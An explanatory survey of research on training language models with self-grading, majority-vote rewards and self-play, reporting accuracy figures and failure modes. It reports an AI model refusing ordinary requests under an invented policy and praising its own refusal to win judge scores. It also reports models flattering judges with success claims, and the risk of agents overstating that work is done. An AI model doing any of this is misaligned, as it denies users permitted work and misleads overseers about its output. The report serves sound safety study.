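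What an experiment can show is how much of the available room training fills.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning off | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning off | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning on | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

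With reasoning off, the gap was more than 90% of its maximum possible size. With reasoning on, it was about half the maximum, and the Judge was slightly too strict on factual questions. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers have the most to gain from further training.

A large gap requires both low accuracy and a Judge that accepts wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and its gap grew less. Zhou's early warning score multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the Judge accepts. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, this gives 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.51. The score ranked the settings by risk before any training, but it requires a sample of questions with known answers.

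Whether inflation appears also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both Solver and Judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 without any clear change in accuracy, but the other two showed no inflation. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more careful Judge would help with open-ended tasks, using judges separate from the Solver. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the large model's own reasoning. They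 then used each judge to train other models on everyday requests.

The judges that scored without reasoning first failed in a familiar way. The trained models came to earn nearly full marks from them, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores even from the large model, but this no longer looked like success once the researchers read the answers.

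One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse requests. It invented a policy that forbade the task, wrote a line marking the end of its response, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples and found this behavior in all of them. For instance, when asked for an essay on habits worth changing, the model claimed that the platform did not allow it to write essays. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. The model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against the baseline on that benchmark, close to the score of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

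The reasoning judges had learned from examples of the large model's reasoning, which probably explains why tricks that fooled them also fooled it. Reasoning judges trained without those examples, and direct judges given the large model's written scoring criteria, both led to the more familiar failure, in which the scores given by the large model fell. In both cases, these scores, which stood in for the truth, at least exposed the problem.

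A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of the results of training with it. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the large model slightly more than a reasoning judge with four billion did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Training with the two judges still produced very different results, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge grades wrongly, and a fixed test set contains few of them.

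In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a more encouraging case. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with rewards from a separate judge model of about 27 billion parameters, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They had adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 answers with known results. After 100 steps, accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave about 72.9%. They found no sign of reward hacking.

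However, the conditions were favourable. The judge was much larger than the Solver and had been adjusted using answers supplied by people, and the Solver was already right on most of the test problems. The run was also short, whereas in the study by Liu and colleagues, scores from the large model began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the models had apparently found the trick. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the Solver mostly failed, their judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but 17% were. Both researchers work for the company that built the judge, so an outside replication would be useful.

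### Rewarding agreement

A Judge that accepts only answers matching its own in effect rewards agreement between two attempts. The voting methods described earlier reward agreement across a whole group of attempts, without a separate judging step. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning votes into rewards. A hard reward, the majority vote from the earlier arithmetic example, goes only to the most common answer. A soft reward goes to every answer and equals the share of attempts that gave it.

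Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose correct answer is 15. Nine attempts give 12, five give 15, and two give 18.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward from an answer key | Hard reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 15 (correct) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The hard reward is wrong for 14 of the 16 attempts, an average error of 0.875, while the soft reward has an average error of about 0.55. If the majority answer, 12, had been correct, the hard reward would have made no errors and the soft reward would have had an average error of about 0.36. For this split of votes, the hard reward has the smaller expected error if the majority is right more than about 48% of the time.

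Both rewards push the model away from the correct answer here. GRPO's formula gives that answer an advantage of about −1.13 under the hard reward and −0.73 under the soft one. The next group of attempts is then likely to contain more 12s and fewer 15s, which would make the vote more lopsided. Tan and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop.

Voting can nevertheless work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with hard rewards based on votes among 32 attempts per problem. On two of their three training sets, the best results roughly matched those from training with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its peak was about 75% of the final performance from training with correct answers.

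The reward the model gave itself jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, much like the model described earlier that answered 0 and still earned full reward.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward of this type they tested, including those based on confidence. The timing of the fall depended mainly on whether the original model tended to be confident when it was right, and much less on the training settings.

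Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of the training problems for this purpose was enough, and the peak came at nearly the same step on every test.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those answers fixed. Training was then stable and reached a similar level.
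- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, as measured by how lopsided the votes were. This delayed the collapse considerably and needed no known answers.

Shafayat and colleagues found that very small problem sets also prevented collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong. When they trained on only 30 problems, the model settled on one answer to each, the votes became unanimous and training effectively stopped. With a large supply of fresh problems, the model keeps gaining reward from anything that makes its answers agree, including giving the same answer to every problem.

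### Why wrong votes often do little harm

These early gains are hard to explain if each vote affects only its own problem, because voting can then only reinforce the answer a model already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect depends on the whole batch of problems in an update, since they all change the same model. At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem itself. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the correct votes share a direction and add up.

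Wilson and colleagues altered the rewards from an answer key and measured how the direction of the update changed. On their scale, 1 means the same direction as with the true rewards, 0 an unrelated direction and −1 the opposite. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule reduced it to −0.13. Real majority votes behaved like the random flips, with a value close to 1 on all five models tested.

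This changes the ceiling calculated in the theory section, which treated each problem separately. Wilson and colleagues tested one model on 134 hard problems before and after 20 steps of training with votes. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training and became correct on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model did not train on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

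Answer keys still did better than votes, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard set of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes. The small errors in successive updates also tended slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. The runs were too short to show a collapse, but the theory suggests why one might happen. A habit of giving the same answer to every problem is an error shared across problems, so a larger batch cannot cancel it.

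### Breaking the self-confirming loop

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tan and colleagues examined which kinds of reward error do the most harm. They trained a small model on arithmetic, deliberately corrupting correct rewards and varying one feature of the corruption at a time. More error slowed learning and eventually caused a collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards closely to the model's own votes helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

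Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two models on different problems and pools their votes. With eight attempts from each, a group still has 16. The reward is a blend:

reward = (1 − α) × soft reward + α × hard reward

Here α measures the two models' joint confidence in the majority answer. If α were 0.56 in the example above, the wrong answer 12 would earn 0.81 instead of 1, and the correct answer 15 would earn 0.14 instead of 0. When confidence is low, the method also trains on fewer of the attempts that gave the majority answer. It ends by merging the two models into one.

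They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over six sets of competition-style problems.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Judging answers without a key | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Soft agreement | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Hard agreement | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
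| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues describe RLER as 6.2% better than the best competing method that uses no answer key, and 3.6% worse than training with one. These are relative figures, and the absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The competing method, from *Co-rewarding* (2025), also rewards a model for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question. In that paper's own tests on three models, ordinary majority voting collapsed, while the version with rephrased questions stayed stable.

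Explicit judging did far worse than any form of voting and roughly halved the model's accuracy. But every agreement reward, including RLER, reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts. This would be expected if voting makes answers more uniform, since a correct answer that appears in only one of eight attempts will usually lose the vote.

Pooling the votes of two models also cannot correct a mistake that both tend to make. When the joint majority was wrong, choosing attempts more carefully reduced the average error in the rewards only from 65.5% to 50.5%.

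## Experiments in which the model also writes the tasks

Most of the models in the last section trained on problems that people had written, so every problem had an answer. Problems that a model writes for itself may be garbled or unanswerable, and rewarding the model for difficulty makes this more likely. Self-play worked for a while in two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, but they use very different methods to determine which answers are right.

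### Absolute Zero: a program checks the answers

Absolute Zero trains one model both to write and to solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. To solve it, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of what it does.

The Proposer starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. For the first two kinds of puzzle, it receives a few earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input. Python runs the program, and the puzzle is valid if the program returns something without an error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output on a second run. For the third kind, the Proposer takes an existing program and adds new inputs and a short description. The Solver receives half of the resulting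 examples, and Python tests its program on the other half, so memorising the visible ones earns no reward.

The Solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted answer, and −1 for a badly formatted one. The Proposer receives −1 for an invalid puzzle. For a valid puzzle, it receives 1 minus the Solver's success rate, or 0 if the Solver always or never succeeds. For example, a puzzle that the Solver gets right in one of eight attempts earns the Proposer 0.875.

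Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, in this way. Its average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. On maths tests it rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training contained only code puzzles. The combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more. A model with three billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2.

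It is less clear how much the Proposer's reward contributed. *CompassPlay* includes a control run that trains only the Solver's role, so the same model still writes the puzzles but gets no reward for writing good ones. In this control, coding accuracy rose from 46.6% to 55.0%, compared with 56.9% under Absolute Zero's full method. Maths accuracy rose from 40.5% to 48.0%, compared with 47.7%. The control was a single run, but it suggests that the gains in *CompassPlay*'s version of Absolute Zero came mostly from practice on valid puzzles with reliable answers, rather than from learning which puzzles to set.

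Python also checks only the answers, so worrying reasoning doesn't lower the model's reward if the answer that follows is right. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, it occasionally produced such reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". In one example, the model wrote about outsmarting other machines and "less intelligent humans".

### R-Zero: the Solver's majority becomes the answer key

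Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, began with two copies of a base model and trained one as Proposer and the other as Solver. The Proposer writes questions, mainly in maths, and no program computes the answers. Training alternates between the two copies:

1. The Proposer writes questions and the Solver attempts each one several times. The Proposer's reward depends on how far the attempts agree.
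2. The improved Proposer writes a new batch of questions, and a filter removes unsuitable ones.
3. The Solver's most common answer to each remaining question becomes the official answer, and the Solver trains to give it.

If p is the share of attempts that match the most common answer, the Proposer earns

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repeating itself. With eight attempts, a question on which four agree earns 1, one on which six agree earns 0.5, and one on which all eight agree earns nothing. The Proposer therefore earns most for questions where half of the attempts contradict the official answer, which is where that answer is least trustworthy. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, a hard puzzle has an answer key as reliable as an easy one's.

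The early results were still good. The table gives average scores that *R-Zero* reports for two sizes of the Qwen3 base model across maths and general reasoning.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| Questions from an untrained Proposer | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 34.9 | 38.5 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 34.6 | 38.7 |

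Each model achieved about half of its total gain with an untrained Proposer, and most of the rest came in the first round. The smaller model's performance fell slightly in the third round.

The questions also deteriorated. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero and tracked what the Proposer wrote. Variety, measured by distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only as the questions became extremely long, which adds new word pairs without adding new ideas. The questions did become harder for a fixed model to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to length and treat it as reward hacking, since a rambling question can split the Solver's votes as effectively as a deep one.

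R-Zero nevertheless averaged slightly higher than Absolute Zero across nine tests in the same paper (48.2 against 46.9 for the smaller model, and 53.7 against 52.8 for the larger). This is weak evidence about the value of an outside checker, because five of the nine tests were in maths, which R-Zero practises directly, and the Absolute Zero figures came from a different paper. Measuring the checker's effect requires an experiment that changes the checks and keeps the tasks the same.

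### Switching off the data gate

In 2026, Pu and colleagues ran such an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base as both task writer and solver. They kept one type of puzzle from Absolute Zero, predicting what a Python program prints, and varied two rewards and a filter.

The Solver makes 16 attempts at each puzzle. Each attempt's grounded reward is 1 if it matches Python's output. Its intrinsic reward is the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, which is the soft reward from the last section. The Proposer's reward, as in the theory section, is 1 minus the Solver's accuracy, here over eight further attempts. Accuracy is measured against either Python's output (grounded) or the output the Proposer claimed (intrinsic).

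The filter, called a data gate, decides which puzzles may join the training pool. When it is on, it admits a puzzle only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, it admits every puzzle in a readable format. Absolute Zero already had a similar two-run check, so switching the gate off shows how that system would behave without the check.

Python has quirks that might affect the result, so Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. For instance, MAX(x, ADD(y, 3)) gives 5 when x is 4 and y is 2.

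| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
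| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, accuracy in Python rose from 0.14 to about 0.7, and whether the rewards used the ground truth made little difference. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 0.01 in every Python run, even when both rewards came from Python. The models also got worse at finding inputs and writing code.

In the tiny language, only the runs with an intrinsic Solver reward collapsed, and the gains were small. Each score comes from 150 problems, so chance can easily move it up or down by 0.04. An accuracy of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence of learning, while 0.18 is strong evidence that the model got worse.

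### Why broken puzzles do so much damage

The two Solver rewards fail in different ways. The intrinsic reward scores each attempt by the share of attempts that give the same answer, so it can be highest on ambiguous puzzles, where the Solver's attempts can match without working anything out. Suppose a working program prints 12, and 10 of the 16 attempts answer 12 while the other six all give different wrong answers. The average attempt gets about 0.41. If the program instead crashes or prints something unpredictable, and all 16 attempts answer 0 out of habit, each gets the full 1.

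Higher rewards on broken puzzles matter mainly because the same model also answers the working puzzles, where a stock answer also earns full agreement once every attempt gives it. In both ungated Python runs with an intrinsic Solver reward, the gap between the reward and true accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Training then gave the model no signal to change, since equal rewards give no attempt an advantage.

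A grounded reward is not based on agreement, but it still needs a stable answer to compare with the Solver's. A Python program that turns a set of words into a list, for example, may print the words in a different order each time, so the Solver can reason correctly and still receive no reward. Pu and colleagues found that the ungated pool filled with such programs, whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. The tiny language cannot express these programs, so none could enter the pool even without a gate. This explains why Solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy there.

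This explanation is incomplete for Python. An uninformative reward should stop a model from learning, but these models also lost nearly all of their initial ability. Training on unpredictable programs must have taught them something harmful, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

More surprisingly, when the Solver had an intrinsic reward and the gate was off, giving the Proposer access to Python's output made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a Proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, so the Solver's attempts at them quickly come to agree. The Proposer's access to Python's output does not help the Solver, because the Solver's own reward never depends on that output.

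This seems to conflict with the claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous puzzles. Both could be true at different stages of training, but the experiment does not separate them. In the tiny language, the grounded Proposer also had a higher final score (0.38) than the intrinsic one (0.18), which is some evidence against the paradox. The paradox is about speed, so these scores do not refute it, but it needs more runs before anyone should rely on it. It is safer to conclude that giving the Proposer the truth cannot make up for withholding it from the Solver.

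### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that let through a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. They set that share to seven different values from 0% to 100%. Both rewards were intrinsic in these runs. They measured the gap between reward and accuracy on the training puzzles, accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind, and an average over a wider mix of tests.

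The gap was the first measure to change, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak rate of 5%, while accuracy on new puzzles barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. Someone watching only the wider average would have missed this almost complete loss of the skill being trained, because the average was still slightly above its starting value at 40% (0.329 against 0.313). It fell below that value only at 70%.

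The leak rate is a share of the bad programs, not of the training pool. If half of all proposals are bad, a 5% leak makes about 5% of the admitted puzzles bad. If 90% are bad, the same leak makes about 31% of them bad. A developer therefore also needs to know how often the Proposer writes invalid tasks, which can change during training.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained with a strict gate for 150 steps could then tolerate a 5% leak. Its accuracy kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 450 it had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. This is much worse than the result of a 5% leak from the start. Late leaks may be more harmful, or individual runs may vary a great deal. Until someone repeats these runs, the thresholds of 5% and 40% are best read as rough.

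The order in which the warning signs appeared is more useful than the exact thresholds. Developers should compare the model's reward with its true accuracy on the tasks it is currently practising, because the relationship between the two changed well before the test scores did. They should then test the trained skill separately at the end. Both measures need correct answers from outside the model, even if those answers are never used in the reward. Python could supply them here for every working program, but elsewhere a developer would have to pay people to check a sample of the model's own tasks.

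In the theory described earlier, Rad and colleagues expect training to keep improving as long as a Judge passes a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Pu and colleagues calculate the same difference for their gate, and it is positive at every leak rate below 100%, so the theory would not have predicted a collapse at 40%. They argue that self-play lowers the tolerance for errors because bad tasks change the Proposer, which then writes more of them. The comparison is loose because the theory concerns wrong grades and the experiment concerns bad tasks, but the feedback they describe is absent when the tasks are fixed.

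### Is a gate enough without the answers?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability, even when the reward has no access to the truth. The gate does have access, because it runs every program in Python and uses the output to establish that the puzzle has a single answer, though it does not pass that output on to an intrinsic reward. The Proposer therefore cannot get a crashing program accepted by describing it persuasively. These runs used an outside check on the tasks instead of on the answers.

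Even a perfect check on task validity does not always prevent collapse. The competition problems in the study by Shafayat and colleagues all had known answers, so such a check would have accepted them, but the model trained on them by majority vote still collapsed.

The gated runs may have stayed stable partly because they ran out of new puzzles. By the end of the strictly gated run with two intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of the Proposer's puzzles were entering the pool, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty. In the gated run with two grounded rewards, learning was fast for about 160 steps, continued slowly on old puzzles until about step 440, and then stopped. The very small problem sets used by Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse in a similar way. A gated run with a steady supply of new, valid puzzles would test whether the gate itself keeps training stable.

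The gate can also let through programs with random output. A program that prints the result of a coin flip, like the unlearnable task in the theory section, passes a two-run check half the time. Requiring ten identical runs would reduce this to one time in 512 but would take five times as much computation.

A filter can also determine the Proposer's reward. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that a Proposer rewarded only for difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to make them appear hard. Its method therefore rewards the Proposer only for tasks that pass a yes-or-no quality filter. This removes the incentive to write broken tasks, whereas filtering the pool alone just keeps the Solver from practising on them.

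### Tasks that no program can check

For most writing and research tasks, no program can check whether the question makes sense or the answer is good. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to such tasks by basing both the tasks and the grading on documents. The Proposer reads a Wikipedia article, looks up related material and writes a task, such as a question that needs a long answer or a request for a plan. The Solver sees only the task and has to search for the information. The Judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the article, writes a list of criteria for a good answer and checks the Solver's answer against each one. The score is the share of criteria met.

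The Proposer's reward has the same shape as R-Zero's but uses the average score instead of the share of votes, so it peaks when the Solver meets half of the criteria. The Judge also checks that each task refers to things the Solver can identify and that it is about the article. A task that fails either check earns no reward for its difficulty.

After three rounds, the average score on eight sets of open-ended tasks had risen for all three models tested.

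| Model | Before | After SCOPE | After training on about 9,000 selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

A separate OpenAI model graded these tests, so the gains don't just reflect the Judge's approval of a model trained on its scores. Scores on short factual questions also rose, from 54.0 to 61.8 for Qwen3-8B, and style is less likely to explain that gain.

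When Kwan and colleagues removed the gates, the Proposer gradually shifted to generic tasks that did not depend on the article. A task like "Discuss the benefits of teamwork" (an invented example) could go with any article, and most answers would still meet some of the criteria. The Proposer would get a good reward, but the Solver would learn nothing about finding information. Qwen3-8B ended at 37.4, slightly below where it had started. The decline appeared only in the third round, and a test after the second would have shown little difference.

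Removing a penalty on long answers was even worse, with a final score of 32.8. The Judge tended to give long answers higher scores, so the Solver wrote longer and longer answers and eventually shortened its reasoning to make room for them. The gates could not prevent this because the fault was in the grading, not the tasks.

The SCOPE gates are a weaker check than Python because they depend on a model's judgment, but they have some advantages over ordinary self-grading. The Judge is frozen, so it cannot drift along with the Solver. It is also given the article, and deciding whether a task is about that article is much easier than judging an essay unaided.

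The quality of the criteria mattered more than the strength of the grader. Varying the grader's size from four to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points, but having the smallest model write the criteria lowered it by 2.8. That model often left out specific facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could pass. A fixed Judge can still be exploited. These runs had only 60 steps per role, far fewer than the models trained by Liu and colleagues needed to find their trick.

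### A small amount of outside guidance

Some developers guide the Proposer with a small amount of human data. Yu and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper on guided self-play, using 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The Proposer receives up to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The Solver trains only on medium-difficulty questions, drawn from both these examples and the Proposer's output.

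The larger of their two models averaged 49.9 before training and 53.7 with R-Zero. It averaged 55.1 with the 1% sample and 56.7 with the 5% sample, compared with 56.0 for a model trained on the full set. The smaller model averaged 50.7 with the 5% sample, well below the 54.3 from the full set. Question length and variety stayed steady, whereas Yu and colleagues had seen them drift in R-Zero.

This is good evidence that light guidance helps, but it doesn't show how. The human examples show the Proposer what a sensible question looks like and also give the Solver some answers that do not depend on its own votes, and the experiment did not test these separately. Developers could find out whether they need human answers or just human questions by running it again with the examples shown only to the Proposer.

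*CompassPlay* uses even less outside material. Its reference set is 32 maths problems with known solutions. The set stays fixed throughout training, and the Proposer never sees it. The Proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that would change the Solver in the same direction as training on these problems would. Python still checks the coding puzzles that the Solver trains on.

Across three runs, this raised average accuracy from 56.9% with Absolute Zero's reward to 58.4% in coding, and from 47.7% to 50.4% in maths. The coding gain is fairly secure, but the maths gain is less so because the individual *CompassPlay* runs differed from one another by about as much as the two averages did. The method also takes about a third more computing time, and when that is equalised, its lead shrinks to about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

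Keeping the reference set hidden seems to matter. In the theorem-proving version, the Proposer could see its reference theorem, and many of its near-copies changed only the names used. In one check, 77.5% of its statements were renamings of this kind, and the novelty measure described earlier cut this to 1.0%. Rewarding the Proposer only for novelty led to fewer solved theorems than rewarding it for difficulty. Rewarding both led to 2,031 solved theorems, only slightly more than the 2,010 for difficulty alone, but it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing.

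*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, by Yu and colleagues, looks at trustworthiness more broadly. It mostly sets out a research agenda but includes some small experiments. In one, the researchers asked language models for 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task the results contained. Without examples, the two most varied models produced the equivalent of about 11 and 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a whole set of existing tasks, the figure rose to 29. This supports the idea that outside examples help limit narrowing, although none of these models was learning from the tasks it wrote.

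Another experiment tested nine judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without written criteria, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With criteria it ranged from 64% to 84%, so even the best judge was wrong about one time in six. Training would push a Solver towards the cases that judges get wrong, but this experiment did not train anything against the judges.

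The same paper proposes several safeguards that it does not test. One is to score a random sample of answers a second time and withhold the whole batch if the two scores differ too much. This could catch someone tampering with the scores, or a Judge that grades erratically. It would not catch a consistent mistake, such as a preference for long answers, because the same Judge would make it again.

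## Self-grading in developers' training and in working agents

Most of the experiments above used small models, which researchers can retrain many times at little cost. Commercial developers also use self-grading, but they usually combine it with other rewards and publish less about its effects. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has described in some detail how it used self-grading for Kimi K2, a large model it released in 2025.

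### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes how the K2 model grades its own work on training tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as writing a research report. Moonshot first uses examples of better and worse answers to teach K2 to judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, compares them in pairs against written criteria and ranks them, and the ranking sets the reward.

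As in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, K2 gains nothing by marking every answer highly, but it can still learn to write answers that it overrates. Moonshot's main safeguard is to keep training the Judge on K2's latest attempts at maths, coding and other tasks with checkable results, so that the Judge's standards are updated as K2 changes.

This outside signal reaches the open-ended tasks only indirectly. A Judge can learn from checked answers to notice a faulty sum, but they give it little help in telling an insightful essay from one that only sounds insightful. Moonshot relies on good judgment carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones.

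K2's results do not separate the effect of self-grading from that of the rest of its training. K2 won 85% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, but the model that Liu and colleagues found refusing requests won even more of them. Human votes are better evidence. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 blind votes, K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard and first among open models.

Moonshot also added fixed rules against reward hacking. An answer may not open by complimenting the user or include a sentence explaining why the answer is good. The criteria also discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot warns that the model may therefore overstate its certainty.

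Moonshot also uses models to write many of K2's practice tasks for using software tools, each with a list of success criteria. A judge model keeps only the attempts that meet the criteria, and K2 is trained to imitate those attempts, so the verdict is used as a filter rather than a reward. For coding, Moonshot adds real environments that run the programs.

It is hard to tell how common such arrangements are. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know about self-improvement at the leading companies only from what those companies publish, and that the companies disclose least about their most advanced systems. In nearly all the research they surveyed, people still audit the results and decide what to deploy.

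### Outputs that praise themselves

Moonshot's rule against self-justification addresses a problem that another developer ran into during training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a model trained to predict what a computer will show after an action, such as the text output by a command. A judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The reward is five times the average score, so it ranges from 5 to 25.

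The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. Self-praise can also work when the model is its own judge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model learned to award its own answer "a full Band 10/10".

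Self-praise is especially hard to spot in this setting because real programs print messages like these. It could also harm the training of other agents, because the Qwen team uses the model as a simulator in which they practise. A simulator that tends to report success would teach those agents that failed actions had worked.

The team used three countermeasures:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's scores and these checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.
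- The judge's instructions sort the content by type. Where only one output is possible, the judge looks for an exact match, so added praise earns nothing.
- The training program sends the judge only the text marked as the prediction. The judge never sees the model's reasoning, which might also contain self-praise.

The first countermeasure is probably too weak on its own. If the ratio sets the weights on a single prediction, a correct prediction that gets 20 from the judge and 25 from the program scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5. A wrong one that gets 25 from the judge through flattery and 0 from the program scores 22.5. Being correct adds only 2.5 points, so flattery outweighs it once it raises the judge's score by about 2.8 points. The other two countermeasures reduce how much flattery can raise the score.

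Giving the judge the computer's real output did not solve the problem by itself. In one version, the judge chose whether the new prediction or one from the original model was closer to the real output. The model learned slowly, because a single choice carries little information and the judge chose inconsistently when both predictions were plausible. In another version, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. The model barely learned, because the judge could not reliably tell very accurate predictions from the real output and often marked those predictions down.

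*Qwen-AgentWorld* identifies the judge only as a language model, so the case shows that a model can learn to flatter its judge, but not whether a model that grades itself would do so more.

### When an agent decides that it has finished

Working agents often grade themselves outside training too. An agent given a goal such as "fix the checkout page" divides the job into steps, decides what would complete each one, does the work and reports that it is done. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 successor to K2, can write, test and debug code for days and coordinate hundreds of agents on one task. A person who checks only at the end may have little evidence besides the agent's report.

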